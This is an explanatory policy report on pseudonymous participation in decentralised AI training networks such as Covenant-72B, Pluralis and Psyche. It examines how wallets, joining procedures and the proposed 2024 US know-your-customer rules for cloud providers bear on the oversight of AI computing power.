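# Pseudonymous participation in crypto training networks and the oversight of AI computing power

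## What are wallet-based training networks, and what is compute oversight?

A wallet-based training network is a set of computers, owned by many different people, that together train one artificial intelligence (AI) model over the internet. People who want to lend a machine join with a cryptographic wallet, the tool used to hold bitcoin, and do not always have to give their names. Through compute oversight, governments try to monitor and steer AI development by way of the computing power ("compute") it uses. Most such oversight works through organisations with a name and a registered address, such as chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories. A training network may have thousands of participants but few such organisations.

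### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. A training run is the entire computation that sets them. In the forward pass, software feeds the model a batch of text split into word fragments (tokens), and the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce those errors. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

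Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP per second is a different thing: it measures how fast a machine works, not how much work it has done.) A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes twice as many, which adds four. A toy model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The start-up Prime Intellect used machines spread across continents to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for this model, the same figure that the research organisation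 Epoch AI reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

The rule is rough because it overestimates the operations needed for designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, and underestimates those needed for later training stages in which the model writes many practice answers before each update. It also depends on facts about the model that the run creator (whoever chooses the model, data and settings and launches the run) knows and outsiders may not. The total can also be calculated from hardware use. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert chip-hours into total operations without looking at a customer's code or data. This works well when one company hosts the whole run, but when two hundred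 hosts each supply a small part of it, each can calculate only the operations it supplied.

Until recently, a large training run more or less had to take place in one building, because its chips exchanged results constantly. In data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, trains it on a separate share of the text, and averages its changes with the other groups after every batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines what happens when the groups are far apart. If a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange over the public internet takes 60, the chips spend 6.25% of their time computing and the rest waiting. Methods such as DiLoCo (Distributed Low Communication) let each group train alone for up to 500 batches before averaging, using a second set of update rules to keep the copies from drifting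 apart. In the example, the groups would then exchange results about every 33 minutes and spend more than 97% of their time computing. INTELLECT-1 used a similar schedule, in which machines ran alone for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for 7. It is less settled how much the method reduces model quality. The paper cites tests in which it matched or beat ordinary training, while Epoch AI reads some of the same research as showing a penalty that grows with the number of groups and, at eight groups, is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training compute.

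These training runs are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models of the time. But their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because it did not expect the networks to gather enough chips; it was less concerned about the engineering.

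### Wallets, signatures and ledgers

In these networks, a contributor (a person or organisation that supplies computing power to a run) uses a wallet to show that they are the same participant as before.

A wallet is a pair of very large numbers, called keys, and the software that handles them. The owner keeps the private key secret. The public key, or a shorter code computed from it, serves as an address that anyone may see. It is easy to compute the public key from the private key, but infeasible in practice to compute the private key from the public one. Anyone can generate a pair on a laptop in under a second, without applying to an issuer or showing identification.

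To sign a message, the software combines the message with the private key and produces a short code, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the holder of the matching private key approved that exact message. If even one letter changes, the check fails. A contributor might sign a request to join a run or a claim to have finished a piece of work. The signature is good evidence that the signer controls the key, but it contains no information about the signer's name, country or hardware. It also does not make the signed claim true, so networks often rely on validators, participants who check or score the work of others.

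Such actions are recorded on a shared ledger. Many computers keep identical copies of it and only ever add to it. They add entries in blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the block before, so altering an old entry would break every later link and the other copies would expose the change. This chain of blocks is why the ledger is called a blockchain. Whatever the computers write there is on-chain, and everything else is off-chain. A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, far too much to store practically on a public blockchain, so the chain is likely to hold short entries about a training run rather than the run itself.

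Wallet users are pseudonymous, though people often call them anonymous, and the difference matters a good deal for oversight. Anonymous acts, such as dropping cash into a collection box, leave no record that connects them to each other. But if an address joins a training run in March, collects a payment in April and joins a second run in June, any reader of the ledger can see that the same key approved all three actions, without knowing whose key it is. If a court filing or a careless post then links the address to a person in July, all three actions are linked to that person too.

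The inference does not work in reverse. Two actions from different addresses may come from two people or from one, since a second wallet costs nothing. Colleagues can share a key, and an owner can sell one. A ledger with five hundred contributor addresses on it is therefore not a list of five hundred contributors. This is a particular difficulty where a network is permissionless, that is, open to anyone who meets its technical or payment conditions without a gatekeeper's approval. (A network with a gatekeeper is permissioned.)

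### Why governments look to computing power

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Published datasets and algorithms are easy to copy and very hard to withdraw, while a chip is a physical object that only a limited number of people can use at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the best-known case for compute oversight on this difference. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is very concentrated. They also warn that such oversight can damage privacy and concentrate power, and say they disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

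These properties do not all depend in the same way on knowing who uses the machines.

Oversight that relies on supply-chain concentration depends least on knowing who uses the chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government can put conditions on these firms without identifying any end users. It learns who bought the chips, but not who rents them later.

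Data centres are easier to detect than what happens inside them. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and most data centres are probably easy to find on satellite images. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts. Its owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines. They also note that decentralised training, if it became practical, might undermine detectability altogether.

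Excludability is the property that depends most on identity. Whoever holds a chip can stop anyone else from using it, and can end a suspicious job by cutting the connection, without knowing who the user is. But the host (the owner or operator of the machines) can enforce a ban on a particular company or army only if it recognises the barred customer.

Chips have published speeds and anyone can count them, but adding up a customer's total compute requires linking purchases across providers. If a rule applies above some total amount of compute, and a customer buys a third of that total from each of three providers, someone has to recognize that the three purchases came from the same customer. This requires a shared identifier, but not necessarily a name. A wallet address could work if each person had only one.

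### Know-your-customer rules

Sastry and colleagues conclude that maps of data centres and their owners "can only tell a regulator so much", because most AI developers rent their chips. They suggest adding reports of heavy use and a requirement that cloud companies know their customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea that comes from banking, requires a business to establish and record who a customer is before or while serving them.

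FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime, starts its history of anti-money-laundering law with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which it says required financial institutions to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep a paper trail. *Prevention of Criminal Use of the Banking System* (1988), a statement by the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, said that banks should make "reasonable efforts to determine the true identity of all customers" and refuse significant business to those who would not show evidence of identity. The statement had no legal force. In the United States, section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 introduced a detailed customer identification duty, and the OCC (2003), which supervises national banks, told them in a bulletin to comply with the new rule by October 1.

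*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. The bank's procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and must cover what to do when it cannot, including when to refuse the account. The bank must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. A wallet address is comparable to an account number without any of this identifying information.

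Egan and Heim proposed extending the banking model to companies that rent out AI chips. Customers above a high compute threshold would supply proof of incorporation, the names and identity numbers of the people who ultimately own or control the business, and a general description of what the computing is for. They acknowledge that US regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duty until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a jump in reports but also to more evasion. Customers split large deposits into amounts below the reporting line, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. AI developers could similarly break a large job into pieces small enough to escape notice.

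Kryś and colleagues think infrequent synchronisation makes this "compute structuring" much more feasible, since the pieces can now run in parallel at different providers with little traffic between them. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Training networks split work this way as part of their normal operation, without intending to evade oversight. A cloud company may see much the same pattern whether it rents eight chips to an honest contributor or to somebody hiding a large run.

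### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training across distant sites, which policy writing often treats as one. In distributed training, a single party coordinates a run over several sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the machines and no central entity coordinates them, as with INTELLECT-1. Usage varies, and Epoch AI applies "decentralized" to both. For a regulator, the two have little in common beyond the algorithms, because a company with ten data centres is still a single organisation that the regulator can contact.

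Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, although developers had made this a goal. Protocols tended to keep either a single server that all model updates passed through or an organisation that assigned tasks and monitored the machines. Kryś and colleagues still class INTELLECT-1 as decentralised, so in practice the label depends on who owns the machines. That sense is also more useful for questions of oversight, so decentralised training here means training on machines that belong to many independent parties and connect over the internet. Whether anyone is in charge has to be checked separately for each network. If a known company launches the run and operates the server, a regulator can approach that company even when every contributor is identified only by a wallet address. Kryś and colleagues see no obvious point of accountability or intervention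 in a true peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate among themselves and keep running when one drops out.

This raises the question of whether existing rules on customer identification, exports and reporting, which were written for identifiable companies, apply to such training runs at all. It also raises the question of whether the public ledger can substitute for identity records where nobody has collected them.

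## What must a contributor reveal to join a run?

Applying rules about customers, exports and reporting requires some information about who is taking part, and in a training network much of that information has to come from the joining procedure. Some networks require a wallet and a small payment, others require an e-mail address or an account with another company, and at least one requires a full identity check. Several call themselves permissionless, but they don't all use the term in the same way.

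### The Covenant-72B run

The largest run without an approval step is probably the one that trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent contributors trained the model over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text. The team, most of whom work at the company Covenant AI, coordinated the run through Subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain on which people earn rewards for AI-related work. Bittensor has many subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules.

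Each contributor trained a complete copy of the model. The organisers expected a contributor to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and some had more. In each training round, a contributor processed 30 batches of text alone in a fixed 20-minute window, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates with the others. Each round included updates from at most 20 contributors. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work and 16.9 had their updates included, so the work of seven or eight went unused.

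These figures also give a rough idea of how long the run took. With 192 sequences per batch and 2,048 tokens per sequence, 16.9 contributors process about 200 million tokens in a round. Reaching 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about 80 days if the rounds ran without a break.

Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 different contributors over the whole run. The group is small and unusual, since few private individuals own eight B200s. The count is based on slot numbers on the Bittensor ledger, and they call 70 a lower bound because a slot can change owners unnoticed. But the number of people could be lower than 70 if any operator held several slots.

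The Covenant-72B team calls its run "permissionless" because nobody had to approve contributors in advance. They contrast it with INTELLECT-1, the earlier Prime Intellect run, which used up to 14 machines with 112 chips in total, all from approved participants. Even so, a Covenant-72B contributor had to pay, hold a slot, supply expensive hardware and produce work that passed the scoring system.

### Getting in through Bittensor

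Bittensor's *Mining*, a guide for contributors (whom Bittensor calls miners), describes the general procedure. The figures below are the defaults, many of which subnet owners can change, so Subnet 3 may have used different ones.

A contributor starts by generating two key pairs, a coldkey and a hotkey. The coldkey holds the money and pays the fees. The hotkey signs everyday messages and sits on the machine that does the work, so a thief who breaks into the machine doesn't get the money.

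The next step is to register the hotkey, which costs a nonrefundable fee in TAO, Bittensor's currency. Bittensor's older documentation says a miner doesn't need a stake (tokens locked up as security). The fee rises by 26% with every registration and halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. Because 1.26³ is almost exactly 2, three registrations every 72 minutes keep the fee level, and a faster rate raises it. The minimum is 0.0005 TAO and the maximum is 100 TAO. Somebody who started at the minimum and registered one wallet after another would reach the maximum after 53 registrations.

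The fee therefore partly serves the purpose of an identity check by making it expensive to flood a subnet with fake participants. But fifty wallets cost the same to register whether they belong to one person or to fifty, and an operator who spreads the registrations over several days pays far less.

Registration gives the hotkey a numbered slot. A subnet has 256 slots by default, and once they are full, each newcomer replaces whoever is earning least. New arrivals are normally safe from removal for 4,096 blocks, about 13.7 hours. At Covenant-72B's pace, a contributor would have 38 rounds to start earning before risking the loss of the slot and the fee.

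No one reviews an application or asks for a name, an e-mail address or a country at any stage of registration. The subnet's owner can adjust how fast the price moves or cut the number of slots to as few as 64, but these settings apply to everyone equally, and the registration procedure gives the owner no way to turn down a particular applicant.

The real selection happens afterwards, when a validator running a system called Gauntlet scores the work. In each round, the validator takes some contributors and runs the model on a small sample of text with and without each one's update, to measure how much the update improves the model's predictions. It also compares the improvement on text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on random text. If the update helps more on the random text, the contributor has probably copied someone else's work or skipped their own, and gets a negative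 score. Faster checks test whether every contributor is online and synchronized with the shared model. Gauntlet combines the results with a running ranking to choose which updates go into the model.

*Covenant-72B*'s training method comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes rewards that depend only on the updates contributors submit. The eight-chip minimum is therefore more a practical necessity than an entry check, because a weaker machine would struggle to finish its 30 batches in 20 minutes. The score does not depend on whether the contributor owns or rents the chips, or on which country they are in.

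Whoever operates the validator has some power to exclude people. A contributor whose scores stay low is left out of the model updates, stops earning and eventually loses the slot to a newcomer. In Gauntlet, this power is used to enforce quality, but an operator could in principle also use it against a known wallet address by scoring that address at zero. The owner could then return with a new wallet by paying another fee.

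Covenant-72B also required each contributor to have an account with Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Instead of sending updates directly to each other, contributors uploaded them to their own Cloudflare storage and gave the network the credentials to download them. So even in this run, which had no gatekeeper on the blockchain, every contributor depended on an account that a company could close.

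### Networks where a company admits contributors

Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on consumer hardware, also uses the word "permissionless". *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributor machines helped train on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Most had consumer graphics cards and came and went freely, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. But every machine had to get past the Authorizer, a component that Pluralis runs and the paper calls a gatekeeper.

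According to Pluralis's *Requirements*, a contributor needs an access token from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Pluralis uses the token only to identify the contributor. The Authorizer does not require a wallet. A Hugging Face account is free and requires a confirmed e-mail address. One account can run two machines at a time. Each machine needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a stable connection of 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay under 80 milliseconds to Pluralis's machines in North America.

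That last condition excludes nearly every machine in Europe, Asia or South America. It is a technical limit, which Pluralis hopes to relax. It applies to the machine's location rather than the user's. Pluralis advises people who rent a server to pick a data centre in the United States, Canada or Mexico, which they can do from anywhere.

According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the client program then exchanges the token for a place in the run, or gets a refusal if the run is full. It downloads a recent snapshot of the one section of the model it will work on, and may have to queue. For the next 400 training steps, usually several hours, the machine only receives updates. For another 100 steps it processes text without affecting the shared model, and then it takes part fully. Contributors earn points on a public leaderboard.

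Pluralis controlled much more than who could join. Contributors could work only on the middle sections of the model, while the company's own machines handled the first and last sections and did the averaging. On a Pluralis dashboard from May 2026, the company's machines accounted for 92% of the computing power and contributors for 8%, though this was a single moment and the share may have differed on other days. Avraham and colleagues state openly that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

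Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a further run in September 2026, Pluralis-13B, which processed 62.4 billion tokens to test a new design. Contributors' machines now pass work directly to each other, where previously it went through central coordinating machines. This removes one of the company's functions from the training itself, though Pluralis still describes itself as the host of the runs.

Gensyn's RL Swarm let people with fairly modest computers train small models together by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Contributors had a wallet but did not have to create or look after it. According to Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, they logged in with an e-mail address or a service such as Google, and a company called Alchemy then generated and stored the wallet keys. The software also created a file identifying the machine and used the Alchemy wallet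 to register it on Gensyn's test blockchain. A contributor who set up several machines with the same e-mail address got a separate identity for each machine, all tied to one wallet.

On the blockchain, such a wallet looks like any other, but a company has an e-mail address for it. Gensyn warns that modified copies of its software, or services that set up machines for other people, may not handle identity this way. Gensyn has since archived RL Swarm, which it no longer maintains, and says no official swarms are running. The code remains public, and its project page still has an invitation to join community-owned swarms.

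Psyche, a network built by the AI company Nous Research, can open a training run to anyone or restrict it to trusted participants. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* explains that the Solana blockchain coordinates the machines. A contributor therefore needs a Solana wallet, and may also need to be on a list of approved participants. During the test phase, Nous Research planned to screen everyone who supplied computing power and to open the network later. OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution* calls this stage "semi-permissioned", and Lidin and colleagues class Psyche's best-known run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, as whitelisted. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as a milestone and announces a shift to other models and other kinds of training. It is less clear how far the network has opened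 as promised.

Prime Intellect also moved from a closed run, INTELLECT-1, towards an open one, INTELLECT-2. The second run used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors generated the model's practice answers, software checked them, and a separate set of training machines updated the parameters. This split lets a company accept help from strangers without giving them the most sensitive step.

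### A network that checks identity

A blockchain network can still check who people are before admitting them. Ratio1, a network that rents out spare capacity on laptops, servers and other devices for AI work, requires its machine operators to pass a know-your-customer check. Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025), in *Ratio1*, compare these operators to franchisees, or to ride-sharing drivers, who use their own cars but have to pass a background check and can lose their access. One reason they give for the requirement is that a cloud company such as Amazon can suspend an account that hosts illegal material, while it was unclear what would happen in that case in the decentralised projects they looked at.

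A Ratio1 operator passes KYC with a particular wallet. That wallet holds a licence, called a Node Deed, which is a unique token on the blockchain. The licence is tied to one machine, whose software checks for a valid licence at startup and won't run without one. Ratio1 can therefore trace any machine on the network to a wallet whose owner it has checked, and it can deactivate operators who fall short of its standards.

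Ratio1 otherwise works much like the networks that don't check identity. It uses wallets, pays rewards in tokens and records the assignment and completion of tasks on a blockchain. The technology therefore allows identity checks, and leaving them out is a design choice. However, Ratio1 is a general computing service and has not trained anything like Covenant-72B, so it cannot show how many of those 70 contributors would have stayed away if asked for a passport. The paper is also the company's own account of its design, not independent evidence of how carefully anyone checks the operators.

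The table sets the main conditions side by side.

| Network | What a contributor needs | Who can refuse or remove a contributor | Rewards | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, on Bittensor | Wallet, non-refundable fee, Cloudflare storage; in practice, eight B200 chips | No one reviews entry; the validator can reject work, and the lowest earner can lose its slot | Yes, as stake credited to the hotkey | Run complete and model published |
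| Pluralis | Hugging Face account, 24 GB graphics card, speed and delay tests; no wallet | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | Leaderboard points | Active; latest listed run in September |
| Gensyn's RL Swarm | E-mail or other login, which creates a wallet; 32 GB of memory or a supported graphics card | No approval step | Participation points | Archived; no official swarms |
| Psyche | Solana wallet; approval by Nous Research in the test phase | Nous Research in the test phase; restricted runs admit only trusted participants | Unclear | Consilience over; degree of openness unclear |
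| Ratio1 | KYC check, wallet, licence token, 16 GB of memory | Ratio1 | Yes, in tokens | Commercial computing service, not a single training run |

### What the software checks and what the terms say

A program or a person enforces all the conditions described so far. The slot does not exist if the fee is unpaid, and the Authorizer rejects a machine if its connection is too slow. Terms of service, by contrast, are a contract that a contributor can often accept without anyone checking whether they meet its conditions. For example, according to Gensyn's documentation for one of its newer tools, anyone who uses the software agrees to comply with the licence terms.

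If a network's terms ban users in sanctioned countries but its joining program asks only for a wallet and a fee, a person in one of those countries can join in the same way as anyone else. The ban still gives the company grounds to remove someone it later identifies, may discourage people who would rather not break a contract, and shows that the company considered the issue, but it does not create a record of where contributors are.

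A company can add a check, such as blocking internet addresses from certain countries on its website. This would achieve little on a network like Bittensor, because contributors can register by sending a transaction from their own command line without visiting a website. Pluralis could enforce a ban more effectively because every machine has to go through the Authorizer, which could in principle apply a ban as easily as it applies the 80-millisecond limit. But it would be checking the machine's location, not its user's, so a user in a sanctioned country who rented a server in Texas would pass.

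### Where a legal identity may still enter

A contributor who gives the network only a wallet address usually deals with several other companies, and some of them may know more about the contributor.

The company that rents out the machine is probably the most important. Anyone who wants to join a run like Covenant-72B and does not own eight B200s has to rent them. Pluralis' *Agora Client* shows beginners how to do this through Vast.ai, a marketplace for computing power, which requires a confirmed e-mail address and a payment method. Giving Pluralis itself an e-mail address is optional in the same guide, so the marketplace may know more about a contributor than the organiser of the run does. If the customer pays with a bank card, a bank has checked their identity. The cloud company Spheron also accepts stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, according to *Pluralis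 Node0-7.5B*, its guide to joining an earlier Pluralis run. A customer who chooses stablecoins pays for the server from one wallet and joins the run with another, and does not necessarily have to give a name for either.

The login and storage providers Hugging Face, Google, Alchemy and Cloudflare each have account details for the contributors who use them. For a free account, this may be only an e-mail address, which a person can create under a false name in minutes. The address can still help an investigator if the contributor also uses it elsewhere.

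Payments can also reveal who a contributor is. A Bittensor contributor needs TAO before they can register, and the simplest way to get it is to buy it on an exchange. Many exchanges identify their customers. Contributors who want to spend their rewards may well use an exchange again to sell them. Both steps can be avoided, because a friend can send the TAO and a contributor can keep the rewards or trade them privately. RL Swarm and Pluralis-8B gave out points, so their contributors have less need for an exchange account.

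A company that sells tokens or licences to the public can ask buyers for identification, even if it asks nothing of contributors later. Ratio1 ties its licence to a wallet that has passed an identity check. Elsewhere, a token sale would identify only its direct buyers, not a contributor who later acquired the tokens from one of them.

A contributor's internet connection can also help identify them. Pluralis's contributors have to open a port so that other machines can reach theirs, and Bittensor's general procedure has miners publish an internet address where validators can find them. If the machine is at home, the internet provider can usually match that address to a subscriber. If it is rented, the address leads to the hosting company, and identifying the contributor depends on what that company asked its customer.

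## Do know-your-customer rules for cloud providers apply?

A hosting company can mostly decide how much to ask its customers. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that nothing obliged US cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. The US government proposed such a requirement the following year, but it appears never to have become binding. The proposal still shows in detail what customer checks for computing power would involve, and how awkwardly they fit a network where the unnamed people supply the machines rather than rent them.

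### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

The US Department of Commerce published its proposed rules, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The proposal is based on two executive orders, which are instructions from a president to government departments. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to new servers before investigators catch up. It required the department to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, also called for reports when a foreign person uses a US cloud to train certain large AI models, and for identity checks by foreign companies that resell US cloud services.

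Neither order placed these duties on cloud companies directly. The department first had to propose regulations, take comments from the public until 29 April 2024, and then issue a final version. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before that had happened. Two months later AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. No final version appears to have followed by late 2026. A proposal creates no duties, so a US cloud company does not have to identify a contributor or report a training run because of it. (Sanctions and export controls are separate law.)

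The repeal did not cover Executive Order 13984, so the department could in principle still finish the rules on identifying foreign customers. The order that had called for the training reports and the reseller checks was repealed, so those would probably need a new instruction from the president or a new law. If finished, the customer identification rules would be a general measure against hackers. They would require providers to identify a foreign contributor who rents a server, but not to find out what the server is training.

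### What cloud companies would have had to do

The Department of Commerce's (2024) proposed regulation covers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means providing processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources. To count as an IaaS product, a service must also leave the consumer "able to deploy and run software that is not predefined". Access to a bare server qualifies, even in a free trial, but access to a company's chatbot presumably does not, since the company has already chosen the software.

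A "U.S. IaaS provider" is any US person that offers such a product. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. American resellers count as providers, but an American cloud company's foreign subsidiaries do not. A "customer" is anyone who contracts with the provider to open or keep an account.

Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account, it would have to find out whether the customer and the customer's beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. For anyone foreign, the provider would have to collect at least:

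- full legal name, or all business names;
- address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- means and source of payment, which can be a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- e-mail address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times.

The provider would then have to verify the identity, using documents or other methods, until it had a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. US banks have to meet the same standard. The proposal is otherwise less demanding than the banking rule. It would not require a national identification number, which the department thought would be too burdensome to verify. Providers could also delete the records two years after the account was closed or last used, while banks must keep theirs for five years after closure.

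Under the proposal, if a customer paid from a wallet, the provider would record the wallet address in addition to the customer's name. The address could not replace the name. The provider's identification program would have to include rules for when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if the provider could not establish the customer's identity. A provider with an approved program to detect and deter abuse would be exempt from the identification duties, but would still have to report AI training.

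Those reports would cover any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer protects the finished model. It would need to report only transactions it knew about, but "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a transaction qualifies, and a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately remaining ignorant.

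The draft did not specify which models were large enough. The Department of Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later and said they might include a compute threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold in Executive Order 14110 as 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of that threshold.

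### When the suppliers are the unnamed party

In an ordinary cloud, the customer trains a model on the provider's machines. The provider is a company with an address and the customer may be a stranger, so it makes sense for the provider to check the customer. In a training network, the strangers are instead the contributors, who supply the machines. The run creator, who wants a model trained, is often a known company that publishes papers about the run.

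If the proposal were applied literally to a network, with contributors as providers and the run creator as their customer, a few hundred wallet holders would have to check the identity of a company already named on the project's website, and nobody would have to check the wallet holders' identities. Each participant's role therefore needs to be compared with the proposal's definitions, which may not have covered any of them.

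Contributors do supply processing power, and one who lives in the United States is a US person. But it is doubtful that they offer an IaaS product. The contributor downloads and runs the network's program and can stop at any time, and the run creator cannot log in to the contributor's machine and install whatever it likes. There may also be no "account", which the draft defines as a formal business relationship. A contributor to Covenant-72B registered a key on a blockchain and signed no contract to supply the run creator with computing. It could be argued, however, that the software is not "predefined" for the run creator, who chose it, and that the blockchain records the dealings between the two. If that argument succeeded, an American with one graphics card would need a written identification program and would have to certify it to the government every year. A contributor in Brazil would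 have no such duty, and where joining requires only a wallet, nobody would know which contributors had it.

The argument is stronger for a network like Ratio1, which rents out its operators' machines so that customers can run their own applications. That is much closer to an ordinary cloud, whoever owns the hardware. If a US company ran such a service, it could well be the provider, and the people renting capacity would be its customers. The proposed rule would still cover only those renters, so Ratio1's identity check on its operators goes beyond what the proposal would require.

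The run creator mostly consumes computing power, so it is hard to see it as a provider, but it may be another provider's customer. For example, Pluralis itself seems to have supplied most of the computing power for Pluralis-8B. If a run creator in that position rented its machines from a US cloud provider, that provider would host most of the run and would have to identify the run creator if it was foreign. The proposal would have worked quite well for this kind of network because so much of the run was in one place.

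Developers who only write and publish a protocol supply code, which does not count as processing, storage or a network connection. That argument would be weaker if they also ran a marketplace, took payment and assigned machines to buyers. Any duties they have as developers of an AI model come under different laws.

The definitions clearly fit when the contributor's host is a cloud company, because the company is the provider and the contributor is its customer. A US cloud company would have had to identify a foreign contributor even though the network itself did not. A contributor who owns the machine has no such provider.

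The draft rule might also have covered Cloudflare, where every contributor to Covenant-72B had to keep a storage account. The draft lists storage as a computing resource, but it is debatable whether a storage account lets the customer "run software". The Department of Commerce wanted a broad reading, and its notice counts content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, as IaaS products. On a reading that broad, Cloudflare would have had to verify the identity of every foreign contributor to the run, including those who owned their chips. It would then have held a nearly complete list of the network's foreign participants, even though the network itself did not require names.

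### Eight rented GPUs in a run of twenty

Suppose a contributor in Brazil rents eight Nvidia H100 chips from a US cloud provider for 90 days and joins a training run with nineteen others, who each rent eight chips from a different company.

Under the proposal, the cloud would have a verified name, a Brazilian address, contact details, a payment source and a log of the internet addresses the contributor used. It would also know from its own billing that the customer had eight H100s for 90 days. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, if the chips achieve 34% of their top speed. On the same assumptions:

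one contributor: 10²⁶ × 8 / 60,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

all twenty: 20 × 1.3 × 10²² ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ operations

The cloud provider could work out the first figure but could not calculate the second from it. Its records would not show that there were nineteen other contributors, who they were, or who had launched the run. It would not know the model's size, what text it was training on, or whether the network had accepted the contributor's work. It would also not know which wallet the contributor had joined with unless the same wallet had paid the bill, in which case the provider would hold the only record connecting that wallet to a verified person.

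A cloud provider might get a hint from its traffic meters that a customer is taking part in a training network, because the rented machine would send out updates at regular intervals for weeks. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount and timing of data leaving a cluster can show whether outside machines are taking part in a training run. But the provider could not tell from this pattern how many outside machines there were.

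The cloud provider would not have had to report the training under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because even the whole run of twenty contributors used only about 1/375 of that amount. It would take 7,500 contributors of this size to reach the threshold in 90 days. Splitting up the run makes no difference at this scale, since it would have gone unreported even if a single cloud had hosted all of it.

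With 7,500 contributors, the answer would depend on whether a rental that only contributes to training a large model counts as a transaction that "results or could result in" that training. The draft leaves this open. Renting eight chips contributes to the training but cannot complete it alone. In each of the Department of Commerce's four examples, one foreign company has a model trained under an arrangement with one American company. None involves a customer who supplies a small part of someone else's run. A cloud provider that did have to report would also be asked for the operations "used in the training run", but it could measure only its own share.

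The outcome depends on the nationalities of the contributor and the cloud. If the contributor is American and has no foreign owners, the cloud has to confirm this, after which the rules no longer apply to the account. This seems to hold even if the run creator is foreign, though that is hard to reconcile with the provision that a report covers transactions "for" a foreign person. If the cloud is a German company with its own hardware in Germany, it is not a US provider. If it resells capacity from an American cloud, it would have had to run the same checks, but President Trump revoked the order that imposed this duty.

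### Industry's objections

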